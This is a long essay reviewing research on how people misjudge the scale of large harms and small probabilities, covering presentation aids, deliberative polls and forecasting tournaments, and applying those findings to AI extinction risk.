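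Two simple aids helped. One showed a stronger and a weaker version of the same programme side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible budget into an annual cost per person helped, which officials could have worked out themselves from the bullet points.

| How people saw the programmes | Officials' elasticity | Money for 1,000 times the impact | Public's elasticity | Money for 1,000 times the impact |
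|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.33 | 10 times | 0.21 | 4 times |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 60 times | 0.46 | 25 times |
| With the calculator | 0.53 | 38 times | 0.38 | 14 times |
| Both aids together | Not tested | Not tested | 0.60 | 65 times |

Both aids worked mainly by making people offer less for weak programmes. Officials who saw a low-impact programme on its own hadn't noticed how small its impact was, as Hsee would predict for a quantity that is hard to judge alone. When officials saw two versions side by side, they could tell which was stronger, but they still made little distinction between a weaker version with a tenth of the stronger one's impact and one with a thousandth.

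Officials who had already used an aid were also no more sensitive when they went back to judging programmes one at a time. A single training session therefore probably wouldn't be enough, and a government that wanted the benefit would have to put the comparison into its forms and briefings.

An elasticity below 1 can be reasonable. An agency has a limited budget, and an official may gain something from launching any programme, however many people it reaches. Officials may also doubt that a programme for a million people would work as promised, although the instructions told them to assume it would. But if the low figure came only from such reasons, a calculator that added no information shouldn't have changed it. With each aid, the officials who reported feeling more certain also outnumbered those who reported feeling less certain, which suggests that the difficulty of the arithmetic was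 partly responsible. Officials may have inferred from the calculator what the researchers considered important, but they could have inferred the same from the three bullet points that everyone saw.

Only 13% of those invited completed the survey, and many had been attending workshops on evidence, so typical officials might do worse. But real funding decisions take months and involve colleagues, which might make them better than the survey answers.

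AI policy would be a harder test because these officials knew exactly how many people each programme would help. A calculator for an AI safety law would need estimates of the chance of a catastrophe and of how much the law would reduce it, and experts' estimates of that chance differ by a factor of thousands. Showing an official what each estimate implies could still be useful. If a $1 billion programme cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%, it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths at $1,250 each. If the programme had a hundredth of that effect, the cost would be $125,000 each, still far less than rich countries commonly spend to save a life.

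### The goal that is easiest to defend

Officials may understand the numbers and still disregard them. In a 1988 experiment by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, people considered two road-safety programmes. One would reduce annual deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds chose the first. Other people saw the same options with one cost missing, and filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Nearly all of their answers implied that saving the extra 70 lives wasn't worth another $43 million.

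Slovic calls this the prominence effect. When people have to choose, they tend to pick the option that best serves the most important goal, because that choice is easy to justify to themselves and others. When they fill in a missing number instead, they have to trade one goal against the other, and they give the most important goal less weight than they do when choosing.

Slovic later used the prominence effect to explain why American governments did so little about genocide. Presidents said, perhaps sincerely, that they valued the lives of people in Rwanda or Darfur. But when saving lives conflicted with national security, they usually chose security, which was easier to justify. This is an interpretation of history, and it treats security as the prominent goal, whereas in the road-safety experiment the prominent goal was saving lives. Unless researchers establish in advance which goal is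 prominent, they can use the theory to explain almost any decision afterwards.

Voters also give politicians a reason to neglect prevention. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US government spending on natural disasters with election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

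The voters may have been reasonable, since people can see a relief cheque but can rarely tell whether a flood wall was necessary or was a favour to a builder. Politicians still have little incentive to prevent disasters, and the problem is worse for extinction, because no relief effort or election would follow it. A politician could gain votes only by preventing it, and the evidence of success would be that nothing happened.

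### Reading leaders' statements in 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that when President Trump was asked in September about the calls for a slowdown, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". His reaction may be a case of prominence, since the goal of beating China needs much less explanation than a small or disputed chance of human extinction.

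But one remark to reporters isn't enough to show a bias. Trump also said that the country could have guardrails, and he may think the danger is low. If so, his position follows from that estimate without any failure to weigh lives. He might also believe that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself, and many people who worry about extinction would agree.

A politician could also make the same statement for electoral reasons. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But hardly any senior congressional staff expected AI to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, so a politician could oppose a slowdown without expecting to lose many votes over it.

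Competition is another explanation, and it applies even to people who feel the danger strongly. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose a leader thinks the race carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, that an agreement to slow down would cut it to 2%, and that slowing alone would raise it to 6% by giving the lead to a less careful rival. This leader should want an agreement very much but keep racing until there is one, and so would look the same to outsiders as a leader who had never thought about the risk.

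Researchers could separate these explanations by privately asking officials to estimate the risk, and then to say how large a Chinese lead they would accept to reduce it by one percentage point. An official who named a large lead in private but always chose security when forced to pick would be showing the prominence effect, while one who put the risk near zero would not. The question would have to cover both slowing alone and an agreement, because the leader in the example would accept almost no Chinese lead for the first but a substantial one for the second.

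## Ways of presenting numbers that have made people more sensitive to scale

Federal officials judged programmes more proportionately when they saw two versions side by side or had a calculator. Researchers have tested similar aids with government budgets, flood insurance, epidemics and charity appeals. Most of these aids change people's answers, but they make people more sensitive to scale only if they widen the gap between responses to large and small harms. Many of the experiments couldn't have detected a wider gap.

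### Giving more, and giving in proportion

Suppose people would give $40 to help 20 children and $44 to help 200. A charity finds a wording that doubles both gifts, to $80 and $88. The charity raises twice as much money, but its donors are no more sensitive to the number of children than before. A different wording leaves the first gift at $40 and raises the second to $130. Donors still give less per child when the group is larger, but the size of their gifts now depends much more on the number of children.

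The power curve for deaths can describe gifts too:

gift = A × N^b

Here N is the number of children, A is the gift for a single child, and b measures how fast the gift grows with N. The first wording doubled A and left b at about 0.04. The second wording raised b to about 0.5, which also implies a much smaller A. Researchers have to ask about at least two sizes of problem to tell a change in A from a change in b.

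The distinction matters for AI because priorities depend on comparisons. If a film raised viewers' worry about every danger by half, they would still rank AI below the cost of living. A film that raised worry about AI alone would move it up the ranking, but the same techniques might work equally well for a trivial danger. Making people more sensitive to scale can also reduce their concern. The officials' aids worked mainly by lowering offers for weak programmes, and people who learned about the identifiable victim effect became more consistent only by giving less to Rokia.

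### Something to compare a small risk with

A chance of 1 in 100,000 and a chance of 1 in 10 million both sound like "almost never", though the first is 100 times as large. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) studied how much help people need to tell such risks apart. The researchers gave participants the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant, along with comparisons to other risks such as dying in a car crash, and tested whether they could tell which plants were safer.

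Kunreuther and colleagues found that people could judge differences between low probabilities only when they had fairly rich information about the context. The researchers concluded that people need comparison scenarios at points along the probability scale, chosen to evoke feelings of risk that people already have. They explain this with Hsee's idea that some quantities are hard to judge alone.

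Hsee's idea has done better on retesting than much of the research on numbing. The international project that failed to reproduce the result about the film star's kiss also reran an experiment that Hsee published in 1998. In that experiment, people who saw only one gift thought a $45 scarf was more generous than a $55 coat, presumably because $45 is a lot for a scarf and $55 is not much for a coat. The project again found a large effect, which confirms the problem with judging things alone but not any particular remedy.

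Comparisons can also distort an estimate. When the Forecasting Research Institute listed events such as death by lightning and asked for odds instead of percentages, the public's median estimate of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. In the chemical-plant experiments, the researchers supplied the probability, and people needed the comparisons only to interpret it. Most people have no firm probability in mind for AI, so they may take a list of very unlikely events as a hint about what sort of answer to give.

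### Billions, dollars and Capitol domes

People also have trouble telling large numbers apart. *Too Big to Comprehend* (2019), by Saiewitz and Piercey, reports that voters' support for proposed government spending did not depend on whether the total was $718 million or $718 billion. The cost did affect their support when the researchers restated it in more practical terms.

In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (2022), Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues tested the effect of expressing amounts per person in four experiments. In March 2020 they asked 392 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how well a measure would deal with the economic damage from the coronavirus. Some participants read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, and others about cash payments of either $1,200 or $24,000 per person. The larger amount was 20 times the smaller in both cases, but it raised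 the average rating by about 36 points for the payments and only about 10 points for the national packages.

That comparison is imperfect, as Boyce-Jacino and colleagues acknowledge, because a national package covers much more than cash payments. In their next experiment, 401 participants learned the costs of the same eight government programmes under time pressure, then ranked the programmes by cost from memory, with extra pay for accuracy. Some saw national totals, such as $3 billion, while others saw the cost per person, such as $10. Guessing would put about 14 of the 28 possible pairs of programmes in the right order. On average, participants who saw national totals got 17.9 pairs right, and those who saw costs per person got 19.2.

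The researchers also tested whether costs per person were easier to remember only because people are used to thinking in small amounts of money. They invented a unit that nobody uses, the "capitol dome", worth $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. A $1 billion programme therefore cost 50 domes. Participants who saw prices in domes got 19.9 pairs right, compared with 18.3 for those who saw dollars, so smaller numbers seem to help even when the unit is unfamiliar.

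The last experiment tested decisions by asking another 399 people to choose which of two programmes to fund. The researchers rotated the prices so that neither programme was cheaper overall. Participants chose the cheaper one 69% of the time when they saw costs per person and 63% of the time when they saw national totals, so seeing costs per person made them modestly better at distinguishing a large cost from a small one.

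On a logarithmic scale, a 20-fold difference looks the same whether it separates $1,200 from $24,000 or $100 billion from $2 trillion. Participants in the first experiment treated these two differences very differently, so Boyce-Jacino and colleagues argue that people's sense of very large numbers must be even vaguer than a logarithm implies. If the same is true of deaths, the difference between a million and 8 billion would feel smaller than psychologists' logarithmic curve for deaths implies.

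Another approach is to keep the large number and add a comparison. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, added short sentences to figures from news articles, restating them as ratios, ranks or more familiar units. For example, 695,000 square kilometres is about the size of Texas. In three experiments with more than 3,200 people, these sentences substantially improved people's ability to remember measurements, estimate ones they had not read, and notice when a figure was wrong. The experiments tested understanding rather than concern, so they don't show that readers would care more about a larger problem.

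Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018) point out in *To Put That in Perspective* that there are many ways to put a number in context. A writer could compare the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction with the death toll of the Second World War, or call them 1% of humanity. Both descriptions are accurate, but one would probably worry readers more than the other.

Dividing 80 million expected deaths by the world's population gives each person a 1 in 100 chance of dying, which is much easier to grasp and close to an American's lifetime odds of dying in a car crash. But a 1% chance of human extinction and a disaster certain to kill 1% of humanity both give each person those odds. Anyone who agrees with Parfit would say that this calculation leaves out the most important difference between them.

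### Thirty years of flood risk

Stating a small risk over a longer period gives a larger number, which is harder for people to round down to zero. If the chance of a flood is p each year, then:

chance of at least one flood in n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested whether people protect themselves more when they see the 30-year figure.

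In the first experiment, 1,076 people received $95 at the start of each round and could pay 45 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $45. Half read the chance of a loss in one round (1%), and the rest read the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds (26%). A lottery chose a small number of participants to receive real money based on their decisions. In the first round, 58% of those who saw the 1% figure paid, compared with about 70% of those who saw 26%.

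The researchers then presented the same kind of choice as a decision about flood insurance. The 30-year figure increased purchases by 15 percentage points in one experiment and 12.5 in another. The increase was only about 6 points among people in flood-prone American counties, but 72% of them had bought insurance without the 30-year figure.

The effect also lasted through 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each one whether there had been a flood. That is encouraging, because people who make repeated choices tend to trust what they have seen more than the odds they have read. The exception was in the flood-prone counties, where the effect disappeared in the round just after a flood. The 15 rounds also took only minutes, so the effect might not last for homeowners who renew a policy once a year and have 15 years to grow complacent.

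The longer period did not clearly improve anyone's judgement. In most of the experiments, the insurance cost exactly the average loss from going without it, so neither buying nor declining was a mistake. In one version it cost nearly three times the average loss, and the 30-year figure still increased purchases by about as much as it did at the fair price. The figure made people more cautious but no better at spotting a bad deal. Real homeowners, though, can lose most of what they own, so they may have good reason to pay more than the average loss.

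Chaudhry and colleagues also varied the length of the period. Periods of 5, 10, 30 and 200 years increased purchases by 14 to 17 points compared with the one-year figure. A 1% yearly risk is about 5% over five years and 87% over 200, so people responded much the same to 5% and 87%. The yearly risk was identical in every case, so they should have responded the same way to the one-year figure too. The researchers conclude that larger probabilities increase the effect, but that people become less sensitive to the size of a probability when the period is long.

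Anyone who presents a risk this way therefore has to choose a period, and the choice can influence how people respond. A summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, suggests that people might not act on a 0.1% yearly risk if insurers describe it as 1% over ten years, and that insurers could instead describe it as 18% over 200 years. But 200 years is far longer than most homeowners expect to need flood cover. Giving both the yearly figure and the longer-term one is fairer. In the flood-prone counties, the share of people who bought insurance was about 3 percentage points higher among those who saw both figures than among those who saw only the yearly figure, and about 2 points lower than among those who saw only the 30-year figure.

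Most forecasts about AI already cover long periods. A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is the same as about 0.14% a year, if the risk is equal every year from 2026. Someone who shrugs at 0.14% this year and someone who is horrified by 10% this century could therefore agree about the risk. But equal yearly risk is a much more reliable assumption for floods than for AI. The danger from AI depends on how capable the systems become and how well people control them, so neither the yearly figure nor the formula for converting it to a longer period can be taken from past records.

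### Infections that double

The coronavirus in early 2020 was an unusually good test of whether researchers could correct people's underestimates of exponential growth, because the true figures appeared daily. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies in the United States that March, late in the month. In the first, participants saw the growth in infections as closer to a straight line than it was. In the other two, participants whom the researchers instructed to avoid that error perceived faster growth and supported social distancing more than the others did.

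This correction moved people's beliefs towards the recorded figures rather than simply frightening them. Changing their beliefs also changed their support for a policy, which many of the other aids have not done. However, the studies measured support within a single session and concerned a very fast-growing epidemic. To show that people's concern had become more proportionate, the researchers would also have needed to test a slow-growing disease, for which the same instructions should not have caused alarm.

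Changing how numbers are presented can help even without teaching people about bias. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele reported in 2020 that people underestimated how many infections a public health measure would prevent, but less so when they were told how quickly cases doubled instead of the daily growth rate. When asked how much time the measure would gain, the median participant answered correctly.

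Researchers could present AI progress in the same way, for example by saying that a measure of capability doubles every seven months, or that slowing its growth would give governments a certain number of extra years to prepare. This could correct a forecast of capability, but it wouldn't show how many people a more capable system might kill, because the growing number is a test score, whereas for the coronavirus it was the number of people infected.

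### One child first, then twenty

In *Unit Asking* (2013), Hsee and colleagues introduced a fundraising method in which a charity asks donors how much they would give to one person in a group before they decide how much to give to the whole group. They argue that donors initially ignore the number of people in need but then want to be consistent, so those who said $5 for one child feel they should give more than $5 for 20.

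In one experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, people said how much they would give towards Christmas presents for 20 poor children. They offered an average of about $18 when they answered directly and $49 when they first considered one child. This method also increased donations in two real fund-raisers, one among 320 employees of a Chinese company and the other among 101 wealthy business students.

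Others who repeated the experiment with imaginary gifts also found an increase, though usually a smaller one. Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, ran two replications and found effects of d = 0.24 and 0.48, compared with 0.88 in the original experiment. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports average gifts of $90 with unit asking and $47 without it, among 984 people who read the original appeal.

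These comparisons don't show that donors became more sensitive to the number of people in need, because no experiment varied the size of the group. A boost unrelated to scale would produce the same result. In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023), Maier, Caviola and colleagues did vary the group's size. Across four studies with 2,045 people, they found that unit asking raised donations, but they found no evidence that people gave more to larger groups.

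The researchers also tried a longer version of the method, which asked people about larger and larger groups. It raised donations further in three of the four studies, but didn't make them grow with the size of the group. In a fifth study, 537 people answered the kind of questions economists use to value public goods. Their answers did rise with the size of the problem, whichever way the researchers asked. The type of question seems to have mattered more than whether people first thought about a single unit.

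*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with 1,979 people. Some read about a kindergarten with 20 poor children and others about one with 200.

| How people answered | Gift for 20 children | Gift for 200 children | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the whole group only | $39 | $75 | 0.28 |
| About a smaller unit first | $63 | $204 | 0.51 |

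The difference between $39 and $75 could have been due to chance, but the difference between $63 and $204 was statistically significant. If these figures are right, the method made people's answers much more sensitive to scale. But the gifts were imaginary and had no upper limit. The standard deviation for the $204 average was $931, so a few people must have offered thousands of dollars, which can raise an average a lot.

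Another result from the same experiment suggests that anchoring, not simply harder thinking about the number of children, affected how much people offered. Some participants first said what they would give to one child, and others what they would give to five. Those who started with five then offered $174 to the whole kindergarten, compared with $93 from those who started with one. The paper counts this as sensitivity to numbers, but the kindergarten had the same number of children either way, so a donor who cared about the total should have given the same amount. A larger first answer seems to have pulled the second one up.

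Charities can also present many victims as one group. *More for the many* (2013), by Smith, Faro and Burson, reports that people donated more to children in need when the children were presented as a family than when nothing connected them, and more to endangered animals when the animals appeared to move in unison. Smith and colleagues argue that people form stronger judgments of a single, coherent unit, so a group with good qualities attracts more sympathy when it seems united. The effect reverses when the victims share bad qualities. In a similar experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues, presenting eight children as a family prevented the usual fall in giving, but people still did not give in proportion to the number helped.

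This method does little to convey the stakes of extinction, because "humanity" is already a single group and the word doesn't seem to produce much feeling. If Yudkowsky is right, talking about the species as a whole may even make people forget the individuals in it.

### Telling people what would happen

People may also underrate a danger because they don't know its consequences. After a nuclear war, soot from burning cities could block sunlight and cause famine far from the fighting, an effect known as nuclear winter. In January 2023 Paul Ingram, of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. Participants read fictional news reports in which Russia used nuclear weapons against Ukraine, then said how the West should respond. Half of them first saw graphics explaining nuclear winter.

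Fewer than one in five people favoured nuclear retaliation. Among those who had seen the graphics, support was 16% lower in the United States and 13% lower in Britain. These relative reductions amount to only about three percentage points. With roughly 750 people in each group, a difference that small in either country could be due to chance. Ingram also tested only one set of consequences. To find out whether people responded to the scale of the famine, he would have needed to tell another group about a much milder famine.

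A much larger experiment on climate change shows that changing people's beliefs can be very different from changing their behaviour. Madalena Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6%. A message designed to produce negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information by 12.1%.

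Participants could also get real trees planted by working through a tedious task. None of the 11 interventions led people to do more of this work, and several led them to do less. Some participants may have been tired after reading or writing. Even so, the message that most encouraged sharing did not lead people to work more, so a campaign on AI that spread widely online might still leave most people doing nothing.

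Most of the 11 interventions did not restate a number, so this is not a test of rescaling or longer periods. But it is a reason to be cautious about experiments that measure only what people believe or say they support. A person who understands how bad an outcome would be may still doubt that an evening's work will help prevent it.

### Which methods suit a danger without a track record

| Method | Error it targets | Main result | Did people become more sensitive to scale? |
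|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing options side by side | Sizes are hard to judge alone | Officials gave 60 times the money for 1,000 times the impact, up from 10 times | Yes, but the gain did not carry over to programmes they judged alone |
| Comparing a small risk with familiar ones | Small probabilities seem alike | People told risks apart only with rich comparisons | Yes |
| Giving costs per person | Large numbers seem alike | People chose the cheaper programme 69% of the time, up from 63% | Yes, slightly |
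| Explaining a large number | Unfamiliar numbers mean little | Better memory, estimates and error-spotting | Understanding improved; concern not measured |
| Stating a risk over a longer period | People round small risks to zero | 6 to 17 points more chose protection, and this mostly lasted 15 rounds | Not shown |
| Correcting straight-line forecasts | People underestimate doubling | Higher estimates and more support for distancing | Estimates became more accurate |
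| Asking about one person first | People ignore the number in need | Larger gifts, which others found again | Disputed |
| Presenting victims as one group | A crowd produces little feeling | Larger gifts to a family, which others found again | No |
| Explaining the consequences | People don't know what would happen | About 3 points less support for nuclear retaliation | Not tested |

Engineers can estimate the risk of flooding from past floods, and economists know how many people share the cost of a budget, but no such records exist for human extinction from AI. Experts' estimates of its probability range from under 0.01% to 99.9%. For each person, that means anything from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to near certainty. Both figures are easy to understand, but restating a probability helps only if the listener accepts it, and listeners have no way to choose between these estimates.

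One solution is to use the listener's own estimate. A researcher could ask someone how likely extinction from AI is this century. If they say 2%, the researcher could explain that 2% means 160 million expected deaths and is about twice an American's lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, then ask whether they want to change their estimate. Some people would probably drop to one in a million, because they had only meant "unlikely". Others might stand by 2% and decide that the danger deserves more attention. Either way, their answers would be more consistent, without anyone telling them which expert to believe.

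A method that makes people's judgements more consistent might not change what they want done, and they could still prefer to spend money on hospitals. When Coleman and colleagues taught people to multiply a probability by the size of a harm, the participants' priorities stayed the same.

Side-by-side comparison looks most promising for choosing between policies, because it can work without an agreed probability. If one safety law would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction and another would remove half, the second would prevent five times as many expected deaths, whether the risk is 0.01% or 20%. People who disagree about the size of the risk could therefore agree on which law does more. They would still need to estimate how well each law works, and they would need the actual probability to decide whether either was worth its cost.

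Chang et al. (2024) argue in *Does counting change what counts* that people respond more to differences expressed as numbers because numbers are easier to compare than other descriptions. A briefing that gave the cost of an AI safety law to the nearest million, but described the danger only as "serious", might lead officials to focus on the cost. A precise figure for the danger could cause the opposite mistake, since readers might forget how uncertain it is.

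A fair test of any of these methods on AI risk would give different groups different probabilities, such as 0.01%, 1% and 20%, and use the method with half of each group. If the method makes people more sensitive to scale, the gap in concern between the 0.01% and 20% groups should be wider among people who saw it. Some people in the 0.01% group might well worry less than they would have without it.

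## Whether deliberation improves judgements of large risks

A calculator or a side-by-side comparison changes how one person reads a number, usually for a few minutes. In deliberation, people spend a weekend or even months reading about a subject, questioning experts and arguing with people who disagree.

Someone who spends a weekend discussing AI risk might learn more about how AI systems work or change their mind about a law. Their forecasts might become more accurate, though nobody can check that until the outcomes are known. Their concern might also start to track the size of the harm, so that a disaster with a million deaths troubled them much more than one with a thousand. Any of these changes can happen without the others. For example, people can change their minds about a law because everyone else at the table did, and a forecaster who correctly puts the risk of a disaster at 1% can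 still care more about a minor local problem.

### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the method is meant to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes America in One Room, a deliberative poll that covered the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy.

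The research centre NORC recruited 523 registered voters from a nationally representative panel, and another 844 as a control group. Both groups rated policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The 523 also received briefing materials with arguments for and against each option, which a committee of people with differing views had checked for balance. In September 2019 the 523 spent a long weekend in Dallas, where the organisers divided them at random into groups of about 13, each with a moderator. The groups held 90-minute discussions of each subject and met together to question experts who disagreed with one another. Before going home, the participants rated the proposals again.

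The control group answered the same questions but did not deliberate. Comparing the two groups lets researchers account for anything that would have changed people's opinions anyway, such as that week's news.

On 20 of the 26 proposals that most divided the parties, the average Democrat and the average Republican moved closer together. Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. But ten months later, their opinions had largely moved back, and a comparison with the control group no longer showed an effect of the weekend.

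The change in their votes seems to have lasted longer. A year after the weekend, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. The gap is surprisingly large for one weekend to produce, and some of it may reflect differences between people willing to fly to Dallas to discuss politics and people who only have to fill in a questionnaire.

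### 962 Americans discuss the climate

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because it is a global danger that many people doubt. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports on a second America in One Room, held in 2021 on climate and energy. Its 962 participants met by video in 104 small groups, and another 661 people formed a control group. Software did most of the moderator's job by running the queue of speakers, limiting each turn to 45 seconds and prompting people who stayed silent.

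By the end, participants' answers had changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants. On 22 of the 27 most polarised questions, the changes also passed a stricter test that compared them with changes in the control group.

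After deliberating, participants also knew more about the climate, agreed more with factual statements about its dangers, and worried more. On average, they behaved as if they had previously doubted the danger rather than been numb to it. Belief rose most among those who had been most opposed to climate policies, while worry rose more evenly. Some participants may still have been numb, which an average can't rule out.

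The researchers surveyed both groups again in October 2022, just before the midterm elections. Participants who considered climate important to their vote were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, whereas the two views were hardly related in the control group. The researchers also estimate that the gains in knowledge, belief and worry led participants to give climate more weight in their vote a year later. If so, deliberation made climate change more salient as well as more worrying, and low salience is the main thing to explain in the case of AI. But the estimate assumes that nothing else, such as a growing interest in politics, raised both a person's worry and the weight they gave to climate.

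Some of the effect on policy opinions probably faded, as it had after Dallas. In Stanford's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, a set of answers to audience questions from a webinar, the organisers acknowledge that people return to their old opinions "to some degree".

### Forty citizens in Switzerland

Recent public deliberations on AI have mostly dealt with products and services. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed algorithms that make decisions about jobs, health care and housing, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum a month later in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Participants were cautious about using agents for medical or financial tasks, but open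 to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) also guided a later forum on AI glasses and other wearable devices. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing their local government's use of AI and approved 35 recommendations. In an earlier assembly, whose results Brookings helped to launch, 40 Americans considered the harms of AI in areas such as health care, online search and face recognition.

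None of these projects was about human extinction. The organisers chose the topics, often for practical reasons. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the project on agents, partly to learn what the public wanted from their products.

An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland is more revealing, because its members chose their own priorities. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 63% of the 734 people first surveyed were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, while 59% were that concerned about job losses. In November 2025, 40 volunteers from the survey deliberated for four days. They grouped their concerns into eight clusters and then settled on five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from AI ones, and responsible use.

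The final list included jobs but not uncontrollable AI. The members did call for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves, and summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". But none of their 20 proposals was specifically about preventing a catastrophe. In an exit survey, 39 members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than they had held at the start.

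Opinion polls show the same gap between concern and priority, and four days of discussion evidently didn't remove it. The members may have decided that the danger was remote, or preferred problems that Swiss authorities could address. Their proposals include a federal AI office, a label for human work and a task force on cybercrime, all of which Switzerland could set up without agreement from the United States or China.

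In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose an assembly to set the pace of AI. It would represent all of humanity and be independent of governments and AI companies. They compare the AI race to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each would rather have a share of the stag, and settles for the hare only when they expect the others to leave. If the comparison is right, rival countries need a reason to trust each other more than they need someone to force them to cooperate. An assembly that gave them that reason would be useful even if deliberation did nothing to improve people's sense of scale, but it would still have to judge how large the danger was.

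### Training people to forecast

Unlike deliberative polls, forecasting tournaments test whether participants' predictions come true. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a tournament on geopolitical questions, such as whether a particular leader would lose office by a certain date. Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who ran a team called the Good Judgment Project, reported in 2014 what had made their volunteers more accurate.

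Three things had helped. Short training taught some volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Some worked in teams, where they shared information and challenged each other's reasoning. After the first year, the project put its best 2% of forecasters, the original superforecasters, together in elite teams. Welton Chang and colleagues later found that the training had made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate over four years.

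This is good evidence that people can learn to forecast better, but only on questions that resolve within a year or so and whose answers are often uncertain. Rare catastrophes differ in ways that the scoring makes clear. The project used a version of the Brier score, which for a single event works like this:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, a mistaken forecast increases the penalty by the square of its distance from the true chance. If an election upset has a 40% chance and a forecaster says 50%, the average extra penalty is 0.01 (0.1²). If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster says 1%, the average extra penalty is only 0.000081 (0.009²), less than a hundredth as much, although the forecaster has overestimated the danger tenfold.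 If the catastrophe is human extinction, the forecast implies 80 million expected deaths instead of 8 million. A person could therefore become a superforecaster while being very bad at telling small probabilities apart.

Forecasters also improve by learning from their mistakes, but nobody could learn from having wrongly called extinction unlikely.

The training's main advice is also hard to apply to AI risk, because it requires counting similar past events. Someone could compare advanced AI with earlier technologies, none of which has killed everyone, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often been bad for less capable ones. These comparisons suggest very different starting estimates, and no score on past questions can show which is better.

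### Four months of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine forecasting with persuasion in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts within their own group, joined teams that mixed superforecasters with experts, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

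The institute couldn't pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100. Instead, it tried out bonuses for those who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. These are the median estimates for 2100, from the tournament's report and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
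|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. In a population of 8 billion, their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI amount to about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths. Both groups answered in percentages, which may have raised their estimates, as it did the public's.

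Four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, since each side should have treated the other's opinion as evidence. They think it more likely that participants looked for arguments that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when a question won't resolve for decades. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

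In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format. One described spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. They knew most of their teammates only by anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls in which people could work out why they disagreed. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

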